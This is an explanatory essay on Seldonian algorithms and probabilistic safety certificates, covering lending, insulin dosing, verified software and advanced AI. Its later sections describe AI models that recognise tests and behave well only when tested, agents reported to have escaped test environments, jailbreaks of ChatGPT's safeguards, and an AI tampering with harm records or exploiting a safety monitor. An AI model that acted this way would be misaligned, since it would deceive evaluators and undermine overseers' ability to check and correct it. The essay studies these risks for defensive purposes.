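Because no one has to list the rules, this guarantee can cover harms nobody thought of, much as staying close to a trusted policy does. But it requires every demonstration to be safe, and it depends on which features the designer chose. A driver who speeds and tailgates at the same time for 4 minutes an hour has the same averages as the safe mixture but is far more dangerous. The designer can add a feature for doing both at once, but only if they have thought of that combination. In a small enough problem, the features can record how often the driver takes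 each action in each situation. This leaves nothing out, but the user needs many more demonstrations to fill the region.

### Describing the harm in ordinary language

The company whose sales chatbot talks customers into debt could simply write, "Don't encourage people to buy subscriptions they can't afford." An AI judge then checks whether each answer violates that sentence. Its verdict becomes g, and the certificate covers how often this judge, given this sentence, will find a violation.

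*Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) separates the explicit constraints in a request from the implicit ones, which the user intends but doesn't state. Breaking an implicit constraint still counts as a failure. The company's sentence doesn't specify whether a free trial counts as a purchase, or what the chatbot should assume about a customer who hasn't mentioned money. Sometimes the user has an answer in mind and expects the reader to infer it, or trusts the reader's judgment. Sometimes the user discovers a preference only on seeing a result, which is a good reason to look at examples before fixing g.

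Instructions to real judges contain such decisions. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs judges to count an answer as safe if it is nonsensical or refuses to help. This makes sense for measuring harmful content, but on a medical helpline, a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score even though it gave no advice to someone having a heart attack.

Wagner and colleagues also prove that once a request is precise enough, it is shorter to write in a formal language. A description in ordinary language needs at least σ + Δ bits, where σ is how much the request has to narrow down the possible results and Δ is the extra length from using a general-purpose language for a specialized subject. A formal specification settles every detail, so its length doesn't depend on σ. If it takes 1,100 bits and Δ is 300, ordinary language can be shorter only when σ is below 800. They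 argue that this gap remains however capable the model is.

The theorem is about length, though, and doesn't show that a capable model would misunderstand the request. It also favors ordinary language for many constraints, because they leave most of the system's behavior open and so have a low σ. Wagner and colleagues recommend mixing the two. The company could describe the bad sales talk in words and state the 5 percent limit and δ as numbers.

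### How well AI judges match people

Recent measurements of how well AI judges match human judgments are encouraging for obvious harms. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a human annotator on whether each of 185 answers gave useful help with something harmful. Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, a majority vote of AI judges matched human labels about 94 percent of the time. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), AI judges and people rated severity on a five-point scale. On a sample of 80 examples, the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

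An accuracy of 94 percent can still be too low for a safety test. The sample in *When Safety Speaks a Language* had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, but a chatbot ready for release gives few harmful ones. If 2 percent of its answers are harmful, a judge that is right 94 percent of the time on both kinds will flag nearly 8 percent of all answers, and about three-quarters of those flags will be false alarms.

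AI judges do worse when recognizing harm requires professional expertise. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an AI judge with two experts on harmful replies from AI counselors. The judge found more than 91 percent of the replies that the experts considered harmful, and it agreed with them on 78 to 87 percent of verdicts overall. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39, because at least 60 percent of the verdicts would have matched by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Different judges also gave contrasting verdicts on the same input. The company should therefore trust an AI judge least with constraints like its sentence about debt.

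Labels on individual answers can also show how many unsafe answers a judge misses after training. Pandit and colleagues trained a cost model on 2,500 labeled examples, then trained a language model against it. Their theorem bounds the average score from this cost model, so it has the same limitation as HC-RLHF's. Of 1,000 answers from the resulting language model, the cost model passed 898, and human experts judged 56 of those unsafe. Safe RLHF's cost model rejected more than seven times as many of the same answers, but 13 of the 230 it passed were unsafe, which is nearly the same proportion.

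### The first translation

In "Alignment as Translation", summarized in the Alignment Newsletter, John Wentworth argues that the central problem of alignment is translating accurately between human concepts and an AI's. People think in terms of debts, lies and injuries, while a powerful AI might represent the world very differently, for example as a detailed physical simulation. To tell the AI what to do, someone has to translate between the two. The methods Wentworth considers all reduce how much translation is needed, but none provides the initial translation.

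The four interfaces fit this description. The labeler and the user have to mean the same thing by a label, demonstrations need features, and a constraint written as a sentence needs a judge that understands it. A user can check an AI judge against crowdworkers and the crowdworkers against experts, but eventually has to accept a judgment without checking it further.

That conclusion leaves open how hard the last step is. Deciding whether one answer would push a customer into debt is far easier than defining financial harm for every possible answer, and a company can ask several people and discuss the cases where they disagree. Premise 3 is therefore too strong for harms that a careful reader can see in an output. It still applies to harms the reader can't see, because the label then omits them just as a formula would.

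Rohin Shah, who wrote the summary, likes Wentworth's view but doubts that translation is the central problem. If bad translations were the main danger, he would prefer to give the AI an undo button or an off switch. He thinks that solution doesn't work because the AI is optimizing something. A company can do what Shah suggests with its sales chatbot. When customers complain about debts that the labelers missed, it can withdraw the chatbot, relabel the answers and run the algorithm again. Each round improves the translation, as long as the complaints reach the company and the damage is small enough to repair.

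## The case that the division of labor is progress

Defenders of Seldonian algorithms consider it progress in itself to have people identify a harm and an algorithm find a way to avoid it, even where the harm remains hard to describe. A company divides the work this way when it withdraws a chatbot after complaints, relabels its answers and retrains it.

### The same measure with and without a guarantee

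The insulin experiment suggests that writing g is not the whole difficulty, because an algorithm with a good measure of harm can still behave badly. For comparison, Thomas and colleagues ran an unconstrained algorithm that returned the range of insulin settings with the best estimated performance. Its objective penalized low blood sugar, but it often chose ranges that made low blood sugar worse.

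Some of those ranges were also worse than the doctor's original by the algorithm's own objective. A better description of harm couldn't have prevented this, because the algorithm was failing at the objective its designers had given it. With 27 ranges and noisy records, the best estimate may just reflect a lucky month, which is what the safety test guards against. Thomas and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran two existing fairness algorithms, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, on the student grades. Each behaved unfairly under at least one of the five definitions.

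The insulin comparison slightly overstates the benefit of certification, since no careful doctor would change a patient's settings because of one good estimate. Sampling error also shrinks as records accumulate, so the guarantee is most useful when data are scarce. But these failures occurred even though the measure was adequate, so certification solved this part of the problem rather than moving it into writing the constraint.

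### Judging outcomes without knowing causes

The second argument is that users know more about outcomes than about what produces them. The UMass Amherst group, for example, found so many possible causes of unfairness in the grade predictions that they thought it unreasonable to expect a user to identify the right one.

Lawmakers face the same difficulty. At a US congressional hearing in February 2020 (House Committee on Financial Services, *Equitable Algorithms*, 2021), the computer scientist Michael Kearns said that consumer finance law usually tries to ensure fairness by restricting a model's inputs, for example by forbidding the use of race. This doesn't work well, because a model can infer race from other facts, such as a ZIP code, and the ban can even hurt the group it is meant to protect. Kearns would rather restrict the model's outputs, for instance by requiring similar rates of wrongful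 rejection across racial groups. A legislator can write that rule without knowing which of a thousand variables are proxies for race. None of the other four witnesses disagreed when a congressman asked whether they did.

However, a user who doesn't know the cause of a problem may constrain the wrong part of a system. Kearns gave the example of Google showing women fewer advertisements for science and engineering. Studies found that the cause was sometimes the auction for advertising space, where other advertisers paid more to reach women, rather than Google's machine learning model. Women could still see fewer of these advertisements even if a constraint on the model's predictions held perfectly. If Google instead constrained the advertisements people actually saw, the algorithm might return No Solution Found (NSF), and someone would have to understand the auction to know why.

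### Making a choice visible

A written constraint also gives people something to dispute. Rayid Ghani, another witness, said that the builders of a lending system have to specify how much worse it is to turn away someone who would have repaid than to lend to someone who defaults. Loan officers had always made this tradeoff, but implicitly and with a lot of variation between them. If that is right, lenders already faced the difficulty of choosing g before the framework required them to write it down.

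Kearns added that auditors can test most definitions of fairness by checking a system's decisions. Thomas told the committee that such tests don't require access to the code if the definition concerns error rates or approval rates. They may require it if the definition forbids using a fact such as race, since a model can treat applicants differently by race even when race isn't one of its inputs.

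These benefits depend on someone outside the company seeing the constraint. Seldonian algorithms don't require a user to publish g or show it to the people it affects. Readers can also approve a bad measure, as experts did when they reviewed the health-spending software.

### Who should choose g and δ

In 2019, Thomas wanted "the user to select the definition that is appropriate", according to UMass Amherst's press release *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*. Three months later, in *Testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services*, Thomas (2020) said that choosing a definition of fairness should "likely fall to regulators and social scientists". Machine learning researchers would advise them on which definitions can hold at the same time, what side effects each might have and what it would cost.

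A good reason to treat lenders differently from a doctor adjusting one patient's insulin is that a lender gains from choosing a lenient definition of fairness, and researchers have proposed more than twenty. The classifier for students from East and West schools failed two definitions and passed three, so a university that chose its definition afterward could have certified the classifier without changing it. Thomas also thinks regulation could protect companies, because a lender that satisfies one reasonable definition can still be accused of bias under another.

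Bill Foster, who chaired the hearing, asked whether any technical problems would remain if Congress said exactly what it considered fair. Thomas answered that Seldonian algorithms could already encode most definitions, although the guarantee would hold only with high probability. A critic could take this as an admission that the only remaining problem is choosing the definition. But the other witnesses doubted that Congress could easily settle on one. Makada Henry-Nickie, of the Brookings Institution, cited a study in which requiring equal outcomes for two groups hurt qualified members of the group it was meant to help. Kearns warned that increasing fairness by race can unavoidably reduce fairness by gender.

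None of the witnesses discussed who should choose δ. A single lender may find a 5 percent chance of failure acceptable, but if a thousand lenders each run the algorithm once with δ at 0.05, up to 50 of them on average could end up with an unfair model while following every rule. To reduce that to one, the regulator would have to set δ at 0.001, which requires more data. A lender has little reason to collect extra data to lower the national total, so a regulator seems better suited to make this choice too.

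### Who answers for a bad choice

Thomas argued that certainty may be impossible. He suggested that regulators require companies to use algorithms that are fair with high probability and to have ways of finding and repairing unfairness quickly. He left open how a regulator could tell bad luck from misuse.

If a lender trains ten models on separately collected data, each with δ at 0.05, the chance that three or more are unfair is about 1 percent. A regulator who found three unfair models would have good reason to suspect that the test was invalid or the population had changed, but a single unfair model would be weak evidence of either.

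Bari Williams, an attorney who testified at the hearing, rejected the excuse that "the model did it" because people create the models. But a certificate can make it easier to blame users, which the UMass Amherst group wanted to avoid. Once the designer has shown that the algorithm satisfied the constraint g, any remaining harm looks like the fault of whoever wrote g.

It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they controlled. Designers would answer for an invalid bound or an assumption they didn't disclose, lenders for poor records and neglected complaints, and regulators for any definition they imposed. If nobody foresaw a harm, a lender could reasonably answer for it from the time customers began reporting it.

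### Keeping experts involved

Leo Anthony Celi, the intensive-care physician who criticized the handover in 2019, had helped develop an AI program for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. He told the Los Angeles Times there was "just no way around" keeping machine learning experts involved throughout.

Thomas's testimony largely supports this position. He said there was no "silver bullet" algorithm for bias, and that fair systems may need attention specific to each use, from collecting the data to monitoring the finished system. The remaining disagreement is over whether a machine learning expert has to provide that attention every time. If so, a small clinic without one can't use the method, even though such clinics were among the users the framework was supposed to help.

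Other researchers share Celi's doubts about relying on an algorithmic fix. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) reports that a team studying clinical predictions found that fairness methods can make an algorithm perform worse for everybody. The team thinks hospitals should also consider keeping a person involved or abandoning the algorithm. Ghani likewise wanted the whole decision process to be fair, including what people do with an algorithm's output. In preliminary work with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office, his group found it could reduce the disparities a biased algorithm might create.

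But human involvement isn't always much of a safeguard. The doctors in the health-spending case barely corrected the software's bias. A person reviewing a certified system helps most when they can notice something the safety test doesn't cover, such as a patient's complaint or an unfamiliar kind of case.

### False confidence

A certificate might also lead people to stop reviewing the system. Suppose a hospital's uncertified system causes a listed harm in 2 percent of cases and an unlisted harm in 3 percent, and reviewers catch half of each, leaving a total of 2.5 percent. Certification then cuts the listed harm to 1 percent before review. If the reviewers keep working, the total falls to 2 percent. If the hospital decides it no longer needs them, the total rises to 4 percent, even though the certificate is valid.

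Nobody seems to have measured how often users misread Seldonian guarantees, but people have overstated them. The press release describes the insulin experiment as "guaranteeing that it would not increase the frequency of hypoglycemia". The constraint didn't limit the frequency of hypoglycemia, and it allowed a 5 percent chance of failure. The release explains elsewhere that the approach is probabilistic, but a patient who read only the quoted sentence would expect more than the algorithm guaranteed.

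Specialists can make this mistake too. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues studied software that came with computer-checked proofs in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). One system's specification did not guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once, and the researchers admit they didn't see this at first. Its developers knew about the omission but understood the technical term for the guarantee differently. If experts can disagree about what a proof covers, hospital managers probably need more than a formula and a value of δ. A plain list of what the constraint omits would help.

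### Where the bugs were in verified software

Verified software also provides evidence on whether certification reduces errors or only moves them. Developers write a specification of what the program should do, which has the same role as g, and a computer checks a proof that the code satisfies the specification.

The three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep data consistent across several computers. The researchers found 16 bugs.

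| Location | Bugs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Nine made servers crash or hang |
| Specifications | 2 | Incorrect programs could pass |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two let incorrect programs pass; one stopped the prover from running |
| Protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate | 0 | None |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. By contrast, a year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

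Verification doesn't seem to have moved the missing protocol bugs elsewhere. Unverified systems also need code to connect them to networks and disks, so verification didn't cause the 11 bugs found in such code. Specifications and verification tools are new places for mistakes, but the five bugs found in them removed protection against future mistakes without having made a server crash or return a wrong result. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified part can fail only if the code has a bug and the specification or the tools have a matching bug that hides it. If each happened independently one time in 20, both would happen one time in 400.

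*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) shows the same pattern in compilers, which translate programs into instructions a processor can run. The researchers generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two major open-source compilers.

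Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a compiler with a computer-checked proof. Six bugs in its unverified front end made it produce wrong code, two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the processor, and there were a handful of crashes. But they found no bugs in its middle stage, which optimizes programs. They had found 49 bugs in GCC's middle stage and 75 in LLVM's. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to their reports. They tested the newer version for about six years of processor time and never found it producing wrong code.

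So certification greatly reduced errors in the parts it covered and helped people see where to work next. Designers of Seldonian algorithms can use the same method on their own proofs. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research* page lists a 2022 paper with a computer-checked proof of some safety components in Seldonian reinforcement learning. Such a proof protects users from errors in the bound, but not from errors in the constraint function g.

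The comparison with g is limited because the programmers who wrote the verified systems weren't trying to exploit their specifications. IronFleet's code prevented duplicate requests from taking effect twice, even though the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues had to disable this feature, by changing seven lines, to show that the program would still pass verification. An algorithm searching for the fastest program that satisfied the specification might have removed the feature. The low number of harmful specification errors in verified software is therefore weak evidence about constraints that an algorithm optimizes against.

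### When AI writes the specification

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies the effort of writing specifications as the main limit on verification, and notes that even experts may overlook subtle errors in them. AI models can write specifications with little human effort, but using them can also remove a protection, which is that an error goes undetected only if the program and its specification contain matching mistakes.

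In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,403 programs people had written for programming contests, 903 of them incorrect. They gave AI models each program and a description of the problem it was meant to solve, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. An incorrect program should fail verification against a good specification.

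Some incorrect programs passed anyway. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but returns the first. It would pass a specification that only requires some number from the list, which is too weak, or one that requires the first number, which repeats the bug in the code. Wang and colleagues tried having the model work out the requirement before it used the code, but more elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem.

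Weak specifications were also common in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, wrote checks to insert into programs. It scored 0.89 for valid syntax and 0.63 for checks that held when a correct program ran, but only 0.26 for checks strong enough to reject faulty versions. A weak check is worse than an invalid one in one respect, because it produces no error message. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), 46 percent of the errors needed only simple changes to helper annotations, and the verifier had already flagged them.

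A company that asks an AI model to write its behavioral constraint, g, faces the same danger. If the model bases g on the chatbot's current answers, it may treat whatever the chatbot already does as acceptable. It would be safer for someone who hasn't seen those answers to write g from the company's policies, and for a different person to then test it on answers known to be bad.

### Certifying a theorem

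A certificate can settle a great deal when people already agree on what it should cover, as in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

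Certifying the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and that experts had carefully vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the proof, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker checked the full proof in under 28 minutes.

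People could therefore be sure that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's guide to the proof was a 265-page draft that still took the main inequality from the Lean version without proving it. This supports the argument that users don't need to understand a solution to rely on it, as long as they know exactly what the certificate covers.

Someone still has to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the release's theorems. Some of these extend the hypothesis to related functions and were not already in Mathlib. Two of the new statements need a strict inequality to exclude zeros that the hypothesis isn't about. If Alpöge had written "at least zero" instead of "greater than zero", the statements would have been false and therefore unprovable, so the mistake would have been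 found. But a mistake that made a statement too weak could have passed every automatic check.

A proof of a correctly written mathematical statement has no measurement gap, because mathematicians wanted to know whether that statement is true. The proof also doesn't depend on a sample or on conditions staying the same. A certificate for a lending constraint has neither advantage, and people disagree about what the constraint should say.

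Regulators could still copy part of the procedure. They could publish a definition of fairness before any lender trains a model, have experts look for cases the definition handles badly, and check that each lender's safety test used exactly that definition. A thousand lenders would then share one carefully examined constraint. Correcting an error in it would help all of their customers, but until someone found the error, every lender would be making it.

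## Whether such guarantees could help with advanced AI

Lenders and hospitals mostly use narrow systems, whose errors people can usually count and undo. With a highly capable, general system, g is harder to write and the guarantee's assumptions are harder to meet. Those assumptions are that the test data resemble real use, that the tolerance covers every run of the algorithm, and that returning No Solution Found (NSF) is safe.

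### Whether the test resembles real use

A junk-mail filter processes an archived message the same way it processes one that arrives tomorrow. But a general AI system may detect whether it is being tested or doing a real job, and if it does, a safety test measures only how it behaves during tests.

Recent models often notice when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use, and every model distinguished them well above chance. The newest model from each major company did better than its predecessors. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites evidence that models show signs of recognizing a test far more often in benchmarks than in real conversations. A model that recognizes a test may still behave normally, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*,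 a press release for an international scientific review, warns that some models can change their behavior when they recognize one.

Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 10 percent of the requests it takes to be real and to none it takes to be tests. It recognizes 80 percent of test requests as tests and mistakes 10 percent of real requests for tests. Its harm rate is then 2 percent in testing and 9 percent in actual use. With 10,000 held-out answers, the certified upper bound on the harm rate is 3.2 percent, so the assistant passes a 5 percent limit. Better judges wouldn't help, because the test answers judged harmless really were harmless.

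An assistant is less likely to recognize a test if the questions come from real requests. This works for a chatbot that answers questions, but a company can't give an untested agent access to real bank accounts. Even a simulated test may not be safe. According to the UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The Seldonian framework, however, assumes that a bad candidate does no harm before the safety test rejects it.

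The way people use an AI system also changes after release. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They advise assuming that conditions will change, because powerful AI will itself create new situations.

Conversations can also run longer in use than in the test. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested twelve models on investigating a simulated software fault while following three requirements and five prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at the fifth turn and 33 percent at the sixteenth, but it always included a required incident number. Of the four models with detailed data, three kept to the requirements better than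 the prohibitions, while Gemma 4 31B was almost unaffected.

All eight rules concerned formatting, so these rates may not apply to a ban on revealing passwords. But most behavioral constraints are prohibitions, and a test of short conversations could certify a limit that the model breaks in longer ones. A user can reduce this risk by testing whole conversations of realistic length. Gamage also found that repeating the rules partway through restored compliance.

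### More than one run

Developers retrain their systems repeatedly, and the failure probabilities allowed for each run add up. After 20 retrainings at δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the chance of at least one failure reaches 1, so it guarantees nothing. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability δ, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

A developer who plans exactly 20 runs can give each a tolerance of 0.0025, which takes twice as much data for the same Hoeffding margin. One who doesn't know how many runs there will be can give run number i a tolerance of δ/(i(i + 1)). These tolerances never add up to more than δ, and the extra data needed grows slowly:

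| Run | Tolerance | Data for the same margin, compared with δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 0.00012 | 3.0 times |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 5.6 times |

The developer also has to be careful about reusing held-out data. Reuse is safe with these tolerances if the only feedback to the search is that the last candidate failed, and the search stops as soon as one passes. The held-out data then don't affect which candidate comes next. A good team would read the failed answers to find out what went wrong, but it would then need new data for its next run.

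Sequential methods also let a company check one fixed system as often as it likes. The idea comes from gambling. Someone who starts with $1, never borrows and makes only fair bets has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. To show that fewer than 5 percent of its chatbot's answers are harmful, a company can bet an imaginary dollar against the claim that at least 5 percent are. Its money grows by 3.2 percent after each harmless answer and shrinks by 60 percent after each harmful one. If exactly 5 percent of answers are harmful, the bet is fair, and if more are, the company loses money on average.

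If the stake ever reaches $20, the company can reject the claim at δ = 0.05, even if it checked after every answer. Reaching $20 takes 97 harmless answers in a row, compared with 59 for a test whose length the company fixes beforehand. If 2 percent of answers are harmful, reaching $20 takes about 250 answers on average. These methods keep the guarantee's error probability valid when the company checks repeatedly, but they can't correct for an assistant that behaves differently in tests.

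### When nothing passes

A doctor who gets NSF can keep the patient's current insulin settings. An AI developer who gets NSF has to keep the current model or, if the system is the first of its kind, release nothing.

A developer whose rivals are about to release has a strong incentive to respond to NSF by trying again with a looser limit or a more flattering measure. The proof doesn't prevent this, so someone outside the company needs the authority to enforce the refusal. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of gaps in British regulation includes pre-release safety evidence, a power to stop, and stronger safeguards for irreversible release. Releasing a model for download is irreversible because the company can't recall the copies, whereas it can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers.

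An agent may also need a fallback in the middle of a job, when stopping could be dangerous. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether conditions still match the assumptions of the safety proof. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of safety rules. A car can often pull over, but it is less clear what an agent should do halfway through reorganizing a hospital's computer network, and someone has to specify a safe fallback for that job too.

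### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Seldonian algorithms learn about harm from samples, which can't rule out a rare catastrophe without millions of trials. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes adding an explicit model of the world. The specification describes which effects are acceptable, and the world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or bounds the chance that the AI doesn't.

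Engineering offers some support for relying on models. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. An engineer who understands loads can show that a bridge is safe without building many bridges to test.

A guarantee proved in a model is only as reliable as that model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001, that lower bound is only about 37 percent for a proof covering 1,000 steps.

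One objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world well enough to stop it. This last argument seems weaker, because a planner needs accurate predictions only about what affects the plan's success. By their own definition, a safety model has to cover every effect relevant to the specification, including side effects the planner would ignore.

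They want the specification to reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally reached through collective deliberation. They rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every situation. The insulin constraint would be around level 3, a handwritten rule for a limited property. They acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as systems become more general. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what people do with the advice.

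They reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. This is a fair defense of their proposal against its rivals, but in making it they accept much of premise 3, that writing g for serious harms is as hard as alignment itself. They also expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict.

Their more modest examples avoid much of the difficulty. One is a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. This requires only a list of the pathogens, not a general definition of harm, and the restriction applies whatever an AI or its user intends. The guarantee wouldn't cover a pathogen missing from the list.

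### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a program based on these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the program's first director. When the program began in 2024, it aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that could verify the AI's safety.

AI progressed faster than that plan assumed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the program dropped a planned machine learning project because AI companies would probably soon develop many of the capabilities anyway. ARIA then canceled a funding round for applications in physical systems, saying that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Open availability also weakens the fallback, since a gatekeeper can refuse only the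 systems that developers submit to it.

Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as the program's director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's May 2026 thesis, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Ammann now wants to make society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software, starting with cybersecurity. The program is due to end in 2027.

The thesis agrees with the critics that the difficulty moves into the specification. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to examine carefully. The program is funding tools to help them find edge cases and hidden assumptions. It is also looking for ways for the people a system affects to deliberate over acceptable risks, and for fair ways to combine their preferences when they disagree. This can take a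 lot of work; according to ARIA, one team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business for its work on modeling supply chains.

Cybersecurity is a promising place to start. Dalrymple suggests a verified firewall for power grids and water systems. An earlier American program showed that verified components could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Specifying which messages a firewall may let through is also much easier than specifying which advice is harmful. ARIA chose cybersecurity because it was urgent and results could come quickly, so the choice isn't evidence that specifying harm for general systems had failed. But the choice moves ARIA's program toward certifying what AI produces instead of the AI itself. People can inspect finished software and prove what it does for every input, which nobody can yet do for a general AI system.

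### Bounding harm when several theories fit

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action just before the AI takes it. The system keeps many theories about how the world works and updates the probability of each as data arrive. It predicts harm using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, rather than averaging the theories' predictions.

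Suppose four theories remain:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 1% |
| C | 1.99% | 40% |
| D | 0.01% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is about 1 percent, so a rule that accepts up to 5 percent would allow the action. If C still counts as plausible and D doesn't, the cautious estimate is 40 percent and the system blocks the action.

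A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of all the theories ranked at or above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious estimate never falls below the true chance of harm. The guarantee covers all times together for the same reason that a gambler making fair bets rarely multiplies a stake by 20. If the true theory's initial probability is 1 percent and δ is 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005, which keeps C and excludes D.

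Nobody knows beforehand which theory is true, so nobody knows how small α has to be. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005, which is small enough for many far-fetched theories to block an action. If the true theory isn't among those considered, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten slot machines, and a machine exploded if it paid out too much. A small α prevented most explosions but blocked nearly every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the agent often caused an explosion. At intermediate values, the cautious rule did about as well as averaging, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. Risk also accumulates when the limit applies to each action separately. Even an agent that knew the true theory often caused an explosion when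 it allowed a 10 percent risk per action. Taking that risk 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

The developer doesn't have to write a safety constraint, but something has to generate data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. The most useful part of their approach for writing g is how it handles ambiguity. If a hospital's records might be complete or might omit half of its injuries, their system could keep both explanations and act on the worse one. A Seldonian algorithm can't do this. They apply similar reasoning to an AI that might tamper with the records of harm. "Harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well until the first tampering, so a cautious system keeps both theories and could avoid tampering from the start.

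This makes an imperfect definition less dangerous, because the user no longer has to rely on a single one. Someone still has to make sure the candidates include the true meaning of harm. It is also unclear how to compute the cautious estimate for a large AI system. Bengio and colleagues would probably train a neural network to approximate it, and they ask how to make sure the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit the network's mistakes.

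### Stating what a safe AI must satisfy

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, starts with formal properties that would make an AI safe (desiderata) and then looks for algorithms that provably have them. One of these properties, the Hippocratic principle, is that the AI should not make things worse, by the user's own estimate, than if the user had worked alone.

Kosoy's proposed algorithm shares a keyboard with the user, and at each step it either acts or lets the user act. The user regularly estimates the chances of eventually succeeding or failing without more help, and the algorithm learns which actions tend to improve those estimates. Related work by Kosoy deals with traps, mistakes that nobody can undo. Many learning algorithms learn by trying everything, so their guarantees hold only if there are no traps or if they can start over. The algorithm in that work instead learns what is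 safe by watching a person, and its proof assumes that the person never falls into a trap and sometimes takes the best action.

Here a researcher writes the general property and the user supplies only estimates, so nobody has to list harms. As with other methods that rely on a trusted policy, the guarantee depends on how that policy behaves. If a user wouldn't notice that a project was damaging other people, the damage wouldn't lower the user's estimate of success. A reader raised a similar concern, that the scheme requires people to have convenient qualities such as well-calibrated estimates. Kosoy agreed that the method was roughly to solve the problem under generous assumptions, then remove them one at a time.

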